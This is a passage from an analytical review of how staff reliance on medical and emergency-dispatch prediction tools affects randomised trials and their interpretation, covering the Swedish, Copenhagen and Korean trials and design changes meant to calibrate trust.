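| Average NEWS on admission | 1.39 | 1.71 |
| Average NEWS at the first alert | 4.11 | 3.76 |

Park and colleagues report a 46% lower risk of cardiac arrest when staff responded to an alert, after adjusting for differences between the groups. But the patients differed before anyone responded. Staff acted more often when the vital signs at the alert were worse, which should make the group they acted on look worse. The patients they didn't act on were older and sicker on admission, which should have the opposite effect. Many of them had also been admitted when the hospital's rapid response team, which worked only from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays, was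 off duty. A patient on a thinly staffed ward at night may be more likely to die for reasons unrelated to the alert.

Park and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, department, season, weekday, and NEWS on admission. They didn't adjust for the scores at the alert or for other illnesses, which they couldn't collect. They checked the result by matching similar patients, but on the same few characteristics, so the check couldn't remove other differences.

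They also calculated an E-value, which measures how strongly a hidden difference would have to be linked to both staff response and cardiac arrest to explain the result. Explaining the whole effect would require a risk ratio of about 3.1 for each link. Making the effect non-significant would require only about 1.5, and night staffing could plausibly be linked that strongly to both.

The timing of responses also causes immortal time bias. A patient can enter the "responded" group only by surviving until someone responds. If she has a cardiac arrest two hours after the alert, before anyone comes, she normally counts as "usual care", even if a nurse would have come an hour later.

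An invented example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose staff would respond to 1,000 patients 12 hours after the alert and would never respond to another 1,000. Suppose also that the response has no effect, so 20 patients in each group have an arrest, 8 of them within the first 12 hours. In the first group, the 8 early arrests happen before staff arrive, so the analysis counts those patients as having had no response. The arrest rates are then 12 out of 992 (1.2%) with a response and 28 out of 1,008 (2.8%) without one, so the response appears to cut the risk by more than half.

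Just a few patients placed in the wrong group could explain the Korean result. If 8 of the 31 "usual care" patients who had arrests belonged in the other group, the arrest rates would be almost equal, at 1.6% and 1.5%. Park and colleagues made the problem worse in their survival curves by counting time from the alert for one group and from the response for the other. The E-value doesn't account for this kind of bias.

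They also found that bad outcomes were ten times as common when staff intervened 20 to 24 hours after the alert as when staff intervened within 4 hours. Delay may well be dangerous, but some of the late interventions may have happened because the patient had suddenly got worse.

Even without these problems, the comparison would measure the effect of responding to an alert. It couldn't show whether having the tool helped patients, because both groups had it.

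### Estimates of full compliance

Researchers sometimes calculate what would have happened if staff had followed every recommendation. For the Swedish trial, they estimated that 72.2% of decisions would have been correct, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.56 compared with the control arm (P < 0.001). That looks far more convincing than the trial's actual result, which was barely significant.

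But the calculation replaces every dispatcher's decision with the model's choice, so it measures how accurate the model is alone. Spangler and colleagues could have made a similar estimate from the control arm without showing anyone the ranking. The low P value is therefore evidence that the model was better than unaided dispatchers at picking the patient with the highest NEWS, but not that giving dispatchers a ranking helps.

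Dispatchers could in principle have done better than the 72.2% from full compliance, because some of their overrides were justified. If they had overridden the model only when they were right to do so, about 79% of decisions would have been correct. Nobody could achieve that in practice, but a tool that helped dispatchers choose their overrides better could lead to more correct decisions than full compliance.

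If dispatchers in the alert arm of the Copenhagen trial had complied with every alert, they would also have treated 2,122 false alerts as cardiac arrests. Blomberg and colleagues left false alerts out of the main analysis, so it would have shown the whole benefit of full compliance without this drawback.

These estimates also leave out how a dispatch centre would get its staff to comply. If managers in Sweden ordered dispatchers to follow the ranking, the dispatchers might stop discussing patients with the nurses, and errors those discussions now prevent would become more common.

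### How a trial changes the people in it

In the calculations so far, reliance is a fixed habit that staff bring to the trial. But staff form much of their opinion of a tool during the trial, and what they see of it depends on the trial's design.

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, use "responsiveness" for the chance that a person follows advice she would otherwise disagree with. They suggest three ways investigators can change it without meaning to. People may respond more if they get the advice regularly, because they like to handle all their cases the same way. They may respond less if a low threshold produces more alerts than they can deal with, or if they see the tool make mistakes.

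The direction of the bias depends on which of these happens. Suppose that following all of a tool's advice would raise the share of calls treated as urgent by 10 percentage points. A dispatcher's responsiveness starts at 30% and rises by 0.4 points for each percentage point of her calls that come with advice. If a trial randomises individual calls, half of her calls come with advice, her responsiveness is 50%, and the measured effect is 5 points. If she gets advice on every call and a colleague gets none, her responsiveness is 70% and the measured effect is 7 points. In this example, randomising calls underestimates the tool's effect in full use.

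Now suppose that too many alerts wear her out. Her responsiveness is 70% with no alerts and falls by 0.4 points for each percentage point of her calls that show one. The software raises an alert on half of all calls. A trial that randomises single calls hides half of these alerts, so she sees them on 25% of calls, her responsiveness is 60% and the measured effect is 6 points. In full use, she sees every alert, her responsiveness drops to 50% and the effect is only 5 points, so this time the trial overstates the tool's benefit.

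Raji and Liu tested their models on data from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw a risk score for every second defendant. They simulated several judges who saw scores at different rates. The estimated effect changed by up to ten times for non-white women but hardly changed for white men. However, Raji and Liu assumed in the simulation that judges' responsiveness to the scores changes, so the results show how large the distortion could be under that assumption and are not evidence that real judges behave this way.

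Wang and Baiocchi extend this idea by separating the effect of advice on a first-time user from the effect of having become used to it. The sum of the two is the effect of full use. They also define a "skilling effect", which is the difference in performance between people who have lost the tool and people who never had it. This effect is negative if the tool has weakened its users' skills.

They then work out how wrong a long trial would be if it randomised single decisions. Take a tool that is right 80% of the time, with advice shown for half of the decisions. Let full exposure change people's tendency to agree with the tool by up to 20 points. Their formulas give:

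| How people change with exposure | Error in the estimated effect of full use |
|---|---|
| They agree with the tool more, whether it is right or wrong | 6 points too low |
| They agree less after seeing it make mistakes | About 1 point too high |
| They learn to follow right advice and reject wrong advice | 10 points too low |

The largest error occurs when people learn to use the tool well, because a trial that keeps taking the advice away gives them less chance to learn. In many of these trials, researchers hope to find an effect of only 5 or 10 points, so errors of this size could easily hide it.

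In the Copenhagen trial, the bias from limited exposure was probably small. The average dispatcher saw an alert about once every twelve days. Showing every alert would have raised that to about once every six days, which seems unlikely to change dispatchers' habits much. False alerts may have mattered more, because they would have made up the same share of alerts in full use, and that share depended largely on the threshold the investigators chose. Strictly, the result therefore applies only to the software at that threshold.

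The Copenhagen trial also could not show whether dispatchers become less vigilant when the software gives no alert. Dispatchers in the trial could infer little when they saw none, because the computer hid half of the alerts. The trial randomised only flagged calls, so it could not have detected any harm in the others.

### Did the tool reach the control arm?

When the same people work in both arms, anything they learn from the tool can improve their decisions without it. This spillover improves the control arm's results, which makes the tool's measured effect smaller.

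Spangler and colleagues checked for spillover by testing whether decisions in the control arm became more accurate over time. They found no evidence of this (P = 0.944). The odds of a correct decision changed by a factor of 1.00 per month (confidence interval 0.98 to 1.01).

That interval is narrow for a single month, but the trial lasted 46 months. A monthly factor of 1.01 compounds to a 58% increase in the odds by the end, while the ranking itself raised the odds by an estimated 28%. The test could therefore have missed spillover about as large as the tool's own effect. It also couldn't detect learning that ended within a few weeks, because accuracy would have been steady for the rest of the trial.

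Other evidence suggests little spillover. Dispatchers in the control arm were slightly less accurate than those in the pilot study. They would also have struggled to learn much from a coloured mark beside a patient's name, especially as they rarely found out whether it was right.

In the Wisconsin trial, researchers looked for spillover by testing whether the order of earlier cases with and without scores affected later decisions, and found no significant effect. Raji and Liu argue that such a test would miss an influence that depends on the overall share of cases in which a judge sees a score. That share soon settles at about half, whatever the order of the cases, so the test would show no effect even if seeing the scores had changed how she decided every case.

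### Dispatchers who asked again

Some of the Swedish dispatchers apparently tried to get around the randomisation. If pressing the button assigned a situation to the control arm, where the screen gave no advice, a dispatcher could press it again.

Spangler and colleagues had expected this, so they programmed the system to assign repeated comparisons of the same patients to the same arm. But a dispatcher could still get a new random assignment by adding another patient to the comparison. If the assignments differed, the researchers excluded the situation.

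Many of the 350 excluded repeat comparisons probably had an innocent reason, such as another patient joining the queue. But innocent repeats should be equally common in both arms, and there were 200 in the control arm and only 150 in the intervention arm. A gap that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

Spangler and colleagues suggest that repeated attempts could also explain why the arms were unequal in size before exclusions, with 969 comparisons in the intervention arm and 876 in the control arm. This is doubtful, because each new draw has an equal chance of landing in either arm, so repeating it shouldn't favor one arm overall. Repeated attempts could explain an imbalance after exclusions, because the excluded comparisons came mostly from the control arm.

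The exclusions may have biased the trial slightly against the tool. Dispatchers probably wanted advice most when the choice was hard. If they repeated the draw only in those situations, the control arm lost some of its hardest cases, and unaided dispatchers looked more accurate than they were. Even if dispatchers would have done no better than chance in all of the roughly 50 excess situations, adding them back would lower the control arm's accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

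The repeated attempts are more interesting as evidence about trust. Someone who thinks a tool is useless doesn't press the button again to see its advice, so at least some dispatchers seem to have wanted the ranking more than the trial allowed.

### When the model changes

Developers update models more often than anyone can run trials. The Swedish researchers retrained their model twice during the trial, in December 2021 because its accuracy seemed to be falling and in June 2024 when the second dispatch centre joined, so the published effect is an average over three versions. That average is probably meaningful, because the updates used the same method with newer data and the researchers found no steady decline in accuracy between updates.

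After a bigger change to the model, the old trial may no longer be relevant. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) shows how to calculate a range for the effect of a new model from a trial of an old one. If both models would give the same output for a patient, the trial already shows how such patients do. If the new model raises an alert for a patient whom no model in the trial would have flagged, the outcome is unknown, so the calculation has to allow for the best and worst possibilities.

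Suppose a new model differs from the old one only by raising alerts for 20 more patients in every 1,000. If the outcome is survival, all 20 might live or all might die, so the range for overall survival is 2 percentage points wide. That may already be wider than the effect of the original tool, so the method is most useful for small updates.

Chen and Oberst also account for trust, which they expect to depend on how well the model performs. They assume that if two models give the same output for a patient, the patient does at least as well with the more accurate one, because staff take its output more seriously. This seems reasonable for correct alerts but could fail for wrong ones, since a doctor who trusts an accurate model is more likely to act on its mistakes. They also assume that when a model raises no alert, staff behave as though there were no model, which would be false if dispatchers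 became less careful when they saw no alert.

Investigators can test both assumptions by including two models of different accuracy in the same trial and comparing patients for whom both models gave the same output. If these patients do worse with the more accurate model, the first assumption is wrong. If patients without an alert have different outcomes under the two models, the second is wrong. Chen and Oberst therefore recommend testing more than one model in a trial.

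The method suits the Copenhagen software quite well, because raising the software's threshold would remove some alerts and add none. Calls that kept their alert would resemble those in the alert arm, and calls that lost it would resemble those in the control arm. The old trial could therefore provide a minimum estimate of the software's effect at the new threshold, which would leave out any further gain if dispatchers trusted the alerts more after seeing fewer false alarms. With only 654 calls, though, the estimate would be very imprecise.

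*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes a compromise called BRIDGE. Investigators reuse data from the old model's trial for patients whom both models consider high-risk, and recruit new patients whom only the updated model flags. This could save a lot of time and money. But if staff had learned to ignore the old model, their distrust would have affected the results, and reusing that data could make a much better model look weak.

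### Designing trials of tools that staff can ignore

Randomising people or sites instead of individual decisions would solve some of these problems. Dispatchers who always have the tool can get used to it, and colleagues who never have it can't learn from it directly. If colleagues influence one another, or compete for the same ambulances or beds, investigators can randomise whole dispatch centres or hospitals.

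The price is statistical. Patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient provides less new information. In a simple trial that randomises hospitals, the required sample grows by this factor:

1 + (patients per hospital − 1) × intracluster correlation

The intracluster correlation measures how alike patients in the same hospital are. With 350 patients per hospital and a correlation of 0.01, a trial that randomises hospitals needs about 4.5 times as many patients as one that randomises individual patients. Randomising Copenhagen's 65 dispatchers would have required a smaller increase in sample size, because each handled only about ten of the cardiac arrests in the analysis. Even with a correlation of 0.05, the trial would have needed only about 45% more calls.

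Wang and Baiocchi propose a more elaborate design, the stepped double wedge. Some staff have the tool throughout, some never have it, and others gain or lose it at staggered times. Comparing these groups shows how staff respond to the tool at first, how their responses change with practice, and whether they have lost any skill once it is removed. In their simulations, when exposure raised agreement with the tool by up to 10 points, the design needed more than about 830 decision-makers to estimate the average effect of full use more accurately than randomising single decisions would, far more than a single dispatch centre has.

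The randomised trial that followed the Korean study avoids most of that study's problems. Kim and colleagues tested DeepCARS in four hospitals, which introduced it one after another in random order. Until each hospital's turn came, the software calculated scores but hid them from clinicians, so the researchers can compare patients who crossed the same threshold with and without a visible alert. No hospital went back to working without the tool, so staff could not carry what they had learned from it into a later control period.

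Four hospitals are very few for a trial of this kind, and the planned sample may also be too small. Kim and colleagues assumed that 6.7% of high-risk patients would have a cardiac arrest under usual care and hoped to reduce this to 4.0%. In the earlier study, the rate was only 2.07% even among patients whose alerts staff ignored. If usual care has a similar rate in the new trial, detecting the same 40% reduction would take more than three times as many patients. A null result in 2027 might then provide little evidence about the model or the staff.

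Kim and colleagues state in advance that their main result will be the effect of introducing the tool, whether or not clinicians follow the alerts. They also plan an analysis of compliance. Deciding this early matters because researchers disappointed by a result can usually find some measure of compliance to blame. The Swedish researchers planned their analysis of compliance but not their estimate of full compliance. The Copenhagen investigators did not plan their analysis of compliance in advance, and they registered the trial only in August 2019, when it had been running for almost a year.

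Kim and colleagues also plan to analyse the patients whose care followed the protocol. Even though it is planned, this analysis could be biased, because it may bring back the differences between followed and ignored alerts. A safer approach is to compare the arms as randomised, measure how much more often staff did what the tool recommended when they could see its output, and divide the effect between arms by that increase.

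To do this, investigators have to record the tool's output in the control arm too, as both dispatch trials did. A good log would also include whether the user opened the alert, what she did next and, if she overrode it, why.

Reporting guidelines already cover some of this. Under CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension of the standard checklist for randomised trials, reports should identify the version of the algorithm and explain how its output contributed to decisions. Under DECIDE-AI, which covers early studies in live clinical settings, reports should state how far users agreed with the system and why they departed from its recommendations. However, Raji and Liu cite a review of 41 randomised trials of machine learning in healthcare that reported poor adherence to CONSORT-AI.

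## Design changes meant to bring trust in line with accuracy

Managers can usually get staff to follow a prediction tool more often, for example by making its alerts harder to dismiss. This may not improve decisions, because staff will also follow more of the tool's mistakes. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the tool's accuracy, case by case. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical decision support, describes how staff accept a tool's errors when they trust it too much and routinely dismiss it when they trust it too little.

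An invented example shows why more trust is not the same as better calibration. Suppose dispatchers at first disagree with a tool's advice on 100 calls, and each call has only two possible answers:

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions if 60 of the 100 pieces of advice are right | Correct decisions if 40 are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 70% | 40% | 66 | 64 |
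| After a campaign to raise trust | 85% | 55% | 69 | 61 |
| After a change that improves calibration | 85% | 25% | 81 | 79 |

The campaign raises the rates at which dispatchers follow right and wrong advice by 15 points each, so they are no better at telling the two apart. It helps if most of the disputed advice is right and does harm if most of it is wrong, whereas better calibration helps in both cases.

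Real tools can also make clinicians more confident without bringing their confidence in line with their accuracy. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were somewhat more confident with a diagnostic tool than without it, though the difference was of borderline significance. Their accuracy was 62.5% when the tool's suggestion was correct and 40.0% when it was wrong, but their confidence did not depend on whether the tool was right. Only 11 of the 57 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reported trust that matched the tool's competence, and three of those 11 also found over-reliance or a similar bias.

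Researchers have tried few of the proposed remedies on real patients:

| Design change | Closest evidence | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer, more precise alerts | A year of medication alerts, without a control group | Real patients |
| Showing the model's confidence | The Swedish dispatch trial and two experiments | Real patients in Sweden; stored images and a mock task elsewhere |
| Judging before seeing the advice | Several experiments | Written cases and stored images |
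| Training on the model's errors | Mostly proposals | Little direct evidence |
| Showing staff the results of a silent local test | One interview study, indirectly | Little direct evidence |
| Feedback on overrides | Indirect findings | Little direct evidence |
| One clear action | An experiment on sepsis treatment | Experimental cases |
| A dedicated responder | A Korean trial with results due in 2027 | Real patients |
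| Involving staff in design | The Copenhagen alert, with no comparison | Real patients |
| Letting the model decide when confident | A calculation from the Swedish trial | Real patients' data, but nobody has tried it |

### Fewer and more precise alerts

If a larger share of alerts is correct, staff have better reason to take each one seriously. A hospital can increase that share by raising the alert threshold, suppressing repeats, or using a more accurate model.

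MedGuard, a commercial tool from Taiwan, rarely interrupts doctors. It flags a drug when nothing in the patient's record seems to justify prescribing it. Earlier work had shown that the usual reason for an alert was a missing diagnosis, so the developers added suggested diagnoses that the doctor can accept with a click. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, followed 44 doctors who used it in a hospital's outpatient clinics for up to a year.

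MedGuard flagged 10,006 of 438,558 prescriptions (2.28%), roughly one per doctor per working day. Doctors accepted its advice on 56.55% of these. They overrode about 43%, which is below the range of 46.2% to 96.2% for other medication alerts in a review cited by Liu and colleagues.

However, the study had no control group, and at least one of its authors worked for the company that makes MedGuard. It also measured how often doctors accepted the advice, without checking whether that advice was right. Adding a diagnosis can easily make a flagged prescription look justified, so some doctors may have clicked on a plausible suggestion without much thought. The low alert rate may have made doctors more attentive, but the study can't separate the effect of fewer alerts from the effect of convenient suggestions.

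Acceptance of MedGuard's alerts fell from 72% to 51% over the year. Doctors may have lost faith in the alerts or grown tired of them, but the group of users also changed. Only 17 doctors used MedGuard in the early stage, and several departments joined later, including surgery, orthopaedics and emergency medicine. If the later users were less inclined to accept alerts from the start, the average would have fallen even if no individual doctor had become less willing to accept them.

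Acceptance also varied widely by specialty. Eye specialists accepted 96.59% of the advice, psychiatrists 24.74%, and rheumatologists and surgeons none, though rheumatologists saw few alerts, so their figure may be unreliable. A single hospital-wide threshold can still produce useful alerts in one department and unhelpful ones in another.

Raising a threshold also means missing more cases. In Copenhagen, alerts were already rare. If specificity had been high enough for about half of them to be correct, the average dispatcher would have seen only about one a month, even with no loss of sensitivity. Dispatchers might have found those alerts more believable, but they would have had less practice responding to them.

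In their Korean trial of cardiac arrest warnings, Kim and colleagues set each hospital's threshold so that staff would get about as many alerts as they did from the old warning system. The software also suppresses repeated alerts on the same day. These choices should keep the workload steady, but the alerts will be more believable only if the new model is more accurate than the old system.

### Showing how confident the model is

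A confidence display is supposed to help staff decide when to check the tool's advice more carefully, and many clinicians want one. The specialists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted to know how certain a chest X-ray tool's results were and where the tool was likely to fail, but did not ask for full access to the model's workings. For the staff in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, seeing the uncertainty in predictions was also central to trust.

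Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested a display of a model's probability with 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, who diagnosed stored breast ultrasound images. The clinicians judged ten images alone, then four more sets of ten with increasingly detailed help from a model that was right 81% of the time. When the displayed probability was below 90%, they trusted the model less, agreed with it less and took longer than when they saw no probability. That is roughly how people should respond to an uncertain model, though the changes in trust and agreement were small, less than 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

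The effect of high confidence is less clear. Rezaeian and colleagues report that it lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, and they attribute this to over-reliance. But they describe this drop as significant (P = 0.020) and a drop of 8.7 points at low confidence as far from significant (P = 0.675), although the two estimates should be about equally precise. They probably swapped two entries in the results, so high confidence may have lowered accuracy by 8.7 points or made no clear difference. The clinicians also all saw the displays in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the comparison.

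Displays of uncertainty can also make people reject good advice. In the mock task in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, pharmacists who saw the model's uncertainty were more likely than those with a black-box model or no help to reject correctly filled medications that the model advised accepting.

The Swedish trial tested a confidence display with real patients. Dispatchers followed red (high-confidence) and orange marks at nearly the same rate, although Spangler and colleagues had expected them to follow red more often. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5 to 7 percentage points, so the colours may have had a modest effect that the trial could not detect, but they clearly did not have a large one.

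One possible reason is that the colours were ambiguous. Red usually means "urgent" in emergency medicine, so a dispatcher could have read a red mark as a very sick patient and an orange mark as a less sick one, and seen no reason to treat the orange mark as doubtful. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) notes that clinicians may ignore information about uncertainty when it is too complex or fits badly into their work, and treat the output as either correct or incorrect. Two colours are not complex, but they appeared on the mark that showed which patient to choose, and the dispatcher may have looked only for the name.

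The cut-off between orange and red may have been another problem. Spangler and colleagues chose it to split the situations roughly in half. An orange mark therefore meant that the model was less confident than usual, but even orange marks were right more often than unaided dispatchers. A dispatcher who understood the colours perfectly might still have followed most orange marks, and would have differed from her colleagues mainly by almost never overriding a red one.

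A better display might show how often similar marks had been right, and how often dispatchers had been right to override them. A label such as "Right in 78 of 100 similar cases" would at least be hard to mistake for a level of urgency.

### Judging first and seeing the advice second

A dispatcher who sees a tool's answer before forming an opinion may never form one. Under a commit-first procedure, she records her judgement before she sees the advice, so that she has something to compare it with. Many radiologists interviewed about chest X-ray tools said they already worked this way.

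Psychologists call this kind of procedure cognitive forcing because it interrupts automatic acceptance. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), it has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have in tasks with a single decision. But the paper also cites a study with 373 participants in which three such methods failed to reduce the influence of biased advice on judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The methods failed particularly with people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may need help most.

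Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomised 70 American physicians, in small groups, to see a language model's opinion either before or after giving their own diagnosis. The cases were written descriptions of real patients, and other physicians graded the answers without knowing who had written them.

| | Physicians saw the AI's opinion first | Physicians answered first |
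|---|---|---|
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

Neither difference was significant. Physicians who answered first scored 75% with ordinary reference sources alone, before they saw the AI's opinion, so scores were higher with the AI's opinion in either order. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for treatment, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first (P = 0.026).

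This is evidence against commit-first procedures when the tool is very accurate. The AI alone scored close to 90%, so physicians who anchored on its opinion were usually anchoring on a good answer. The result might be different with a tool that was often wrong, because a first judgement should be most valuable then.

Everett and colleagues also found signs that the AI anchored on the physicians' answers. They had instructed it to analyse each case independently, but the text it received included the physician's answer, and its analysis seemed to shift towards that answer. A second opinion is less useful if it is influenced by the first. The Swedish model would not have this problem if dispatchers recorded their choices separately, because the model would never receive them.

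Committing to an answer can make people too reluctant to change it. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists adopted correct advice in only 10.04% of the cases they had first gotten wrong, and gave up a correct answer for incorrect advice in 14.4% of the cases where they could have. Like the people who judged hotel reviews, they mostly kept their first answers, and their accuracy hardly improved.

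In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a non-clinical study, participants were right 37.0% of the time alone and 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's answer. They knew the AI was right about 76% of the time, but they gained only about a third of what they could have gained by copying it. Adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reports better results. Clinicians working on written kidney cases listed the right diagnosis among their top three 57.5% of the time with AI and 37.2% without it, and they seldom replaced a right first answer with a wrong one. But the AI alone was right 77.1% of the time by the same measure, so clinicians using it achieved only about half of the possible gain.

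Making a first judgement before seeing an AI's advice does not always protect people from bad advice, especially beginners. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people read stored X-rays before and after seeing an AI's decision and a heatmap. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Among students, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 points.

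Another design shows the advice only when it contradicts the person's own judgement. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested this with people who judged whether two photographs showed the same person. When the advice contradicted them, they switched to it 59% of the time if it was right and 16% of the time if it was wrong. That 43-point gap suggests they were far better than the dermatologists at telling which advice to accept, though people may find it easier to recheck two photographs than a clinical judgement. Overall performance was still not significantly better than when people always saw the advice.

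In Copenhagen, this variation would have raised an alert only when the dispatcher had not already sent a full cardiac arrest response, making alerts about 70% rarer. But according to the calculation of extra responses, only about 3.4% of the remaining alerts would have been correct, compared with 17.8% of all alerts. The change would have removed the alerts that repeat what a dispatcher already suspects, which are annoying but also the most likely to show her that the software is right.

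A commit-first procedure would fit the Swedish task better. Before pressing the button, the dispatcher could mark the patient she would choose, which would add a few seconds to a decision that usually takes more than a minute. It would also give researchers a record of her first judgement, which they need to work out which overrides were mistaken.

### Training on where the model errs

Ordinary training, such as the staff meetings in Copenhagen, covers what a tool is for and how to use it. Training meant to calibrate trust would also cover the kinds of cases in which the tool tends to be wrong. This could reduce the loss from following the tool's advice when it is wrong, which encouraging staff to trust the tool can't do.

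Zicari and colleagues argue that dispatchers can justify ignoring an alert only if they know how the Copenhagen software can produce false ones. Dispatchers could also learn when to give little weight to the absence of an alert, for instance when the caller has a heavy dialect or is not beside the patient. But such training helps only if the errors follow a pattern that dispatchers can recognise during a call.

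Simulated errors may give staff more practice than real ones, which are too rare to learn from. Hunter and colleagues compare their reliance drills, in which an investigator secretly plants wrong advice, to the fake scam emails companies use to test employees. They suggest first giving a simple warning to anyone who accepts the planted advice, then a course with checklists and guided reflection to anyone who keeps accepting it. They also want investigators to debrief people after each drill and watch for damage to morale, because staff may become anxious if they expect to be tricked at any moment.

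The proposal comes without trial data. Drills aimed only at over-reliance would also be a poor fit for dispatchers who may have trusted their software too little. Simulated calls with correct but surprising alerts would suit them better. A fair set of exercises would include both correct and incorrect alerts, in roughly the same proportions as on real calls, because staff would otherwise learn to expect the error rate of the exercises.

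### Silent local tests

In a silent test, the software runs on real cases, but the people making decisions don't see its output. Researchers later compare its predictions with what happened. Staff who see the results can judge how well the tool predicted outcomes for their own patients before they have to decide whether to follow it.

There are good reasons to test a model locally. Kim and colleagues describe Pacmed, a commercial model that had European regulatory clearance but performed much worse at an independent hospital until its developers retrained it. Staff who distrust a model from elsewhere may therefore be right. In one interview study, mental health screeners worried less about bias because the model was trained on the same data they used. This suggests that local evidence can reassure people, but familiar data do not guarantee accurate predictions, so knowing the data is not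 quite the same as seeing test results.

A silent test can be short in a large dispatch centre. The Copenhagen software processed calls for about 69 cardiac arrests a month, so about three months of calls would be enough to estimate its sensitivity to within 5 percentage points.

The control arms of both dispatch trials already contain this kind of information. In Copenhagen, the computer generated alerts for 32 arrests that dispatchers, who were not shown the alerts, then failed to recognise. Recordings of those calls, marked with the time each alert would have appeared, might have persuaded a sceptical dispatcher better than a percentage. The Korean hospitals calculated hidden scores before they introduced the tool, so they too could show staff similar cases.

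The main objection to a silent test is that someone may die while the software hides a correct alert. Hiding alerts is easier to defend while nobody knows whether they help, but the risk is a reason to keep the test short. A silent test also can't show how staff will respond to the alerts, and its results may become outdated if the patients or the model change.

### Feedback on overrides

To match their trust in a tool to its accuracy, users need to find out whether they or the tool was right. In Copenhagen, ambulance crews had no structured way to report back to dispatchers, and Zicari and colleagues contrast this lack of opportunity to learn with practice in aviation security. An experiment by Ahn and colleagues, cited by Rezaeian and colleagues, provides some indirect evidence that feedback matters. Explanations made a model easier to interpret but did not significantly improve trust or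 performance, while feedback on outcomes seemed more important.

Pooling feedback would help dispatchers learn the tool's accuracy much faster. The sceptical dispatcher in the earlier example learned only from her own alerts, and her estimate of the share that were correct would have taken about eight years to get close to the true figure. The dispatchers together saw about 160 alerts a month. If each dispatcher learned the outcome of every alert and gave colleagues' alerts as much weight as her own, the sceptical dispatcher's estimate would get that close in about six weeks.

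The choice of feedback cases matters as much as their number. If managers send dispatchers only the cardiac arrests they missed after overriding an alert, the dispatchers will conclude that overriding is dangerous and accept too many alerts. If they hear only about false alarms, they will conclude that overriding is safe and accept too few. They would need to see the outcomes of accepted and overridden alerts together. Managers would also have to keep the feedback separate from discipline, or they might lose the dispatchers' cooperation.

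### One clear action and someone to take it

A tool can recommend an action instead of leaving staff to work out how to respond to a risk score. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared a display that recommended one treatment with two that gave options and more detailed information. Seven participants wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient, and five of the seven had seen the single recommendation. One felt "like someone else was watching over me judging my decision". The researchers suggest that the displays of options took more effort to read and so drew attention away from the patient.

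Seven comments out of 353 are slim evidence, but the idea is plausible. A blunt recommendation may leave people more time to think, at least when it contradicts a view they have already formed, even though it is often assumed to discourage thought.

Some clinicians do not want a tool to give them an answer. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment with time-critical medical decisions, twelve participants ignored the AI's recommendations. Participants generally had fewer concerns about a version that only gathered and summarised relevant information. A surgical trainee said that in real time "I may be more afraid to go against what the AI says". A clear recommendation may therefore have the most influence on the people least able to tell when it is wrong.

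Kim and colleagues describe two hospital trials that are also relevant to the choice between showing a risk and prompting a response. In the CoMET trial, a passive display showed staff each patient's risk of getting worse, and outcomes did not improve. In the CONCERN trial, a warning system based on nurses' records was followed by significantly fewer deaths. The two systems used different information, and the CONCERN trial took place largely where researchers had developed the model, so the display may not explain the difference in outcomes.

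A hospital can also make a particular person or team responsible for answering alerts. In the Korean trial, each hospital's rapid response team reviews the patients the software flags, and ward staff then receive advice to reassess them. A team that handles many alerts gets more practice at judging them than a nurse who sees one a month. But the hospitals did not add staff, and nobody has to follow the advice. Both limits mattered in the trial of blood thinners for children, where the specialist reviewed charts only on weekdays and the doctors could decline her advice.

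Copenhagen's software raised only about eleven alerts a day for the whole centre, so a second dispatcher could in principle have listened in on every flagged call. She might have found it easier to take the alert seriously, because she would not have spent the previous minute forming an opinion about the caller. But she would have had to join the call within seconds and quickly understand what had already happened.

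### Involving staff in the design

Staff know when an alert would interrupt them and which information they already have. Involving them in the design can prevent mistakes such as the sepsis alert that appeared every time a doctor opened a chart. It may also make them more willing to try the tool.

But people who help design an alert won't necessarily choose one that changes their own behaviour. Zicari and colleagues suggest that the dispatchers who helped design the Copenhagen alert may have preferred one that put little pressure on them. The researchers also wonder whether the alert should have used sound as well as a symbol on the screen. Nobody compared different versions, so there is no evidence that a more forceful alert would have worked better. Four in five alerts were wrong, and adding sound would have drawn more attention to those too.

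The centre could let dispatchers propose several designs, test these in simulated calls, and keep the one that leads to the best decisions on both correct and false alerts. This would be better than asking dispatchers what they like, which can't settle the choice. They would still have a say in the design, but the centre would not have to rely on their predictions of how they would respond to it.

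### Mandatory compliance

A dispatch centre could avoid the problem of trust by ordering staff to follow the tool. Zicari and colleagues set out an argument for this. A person in cardiac arrest is equally harmed if help fails to come because the software missed the arrest or because a dispatcher ignored a correct alert. If the software is more sensitive than the dispatchers, letting them ignore its alerts will lead to more deaths than requiring them to follow it. Some of the specialists even thought a fully autonomous system might be safer than one with too many human decisions, provided it was highly accurate.

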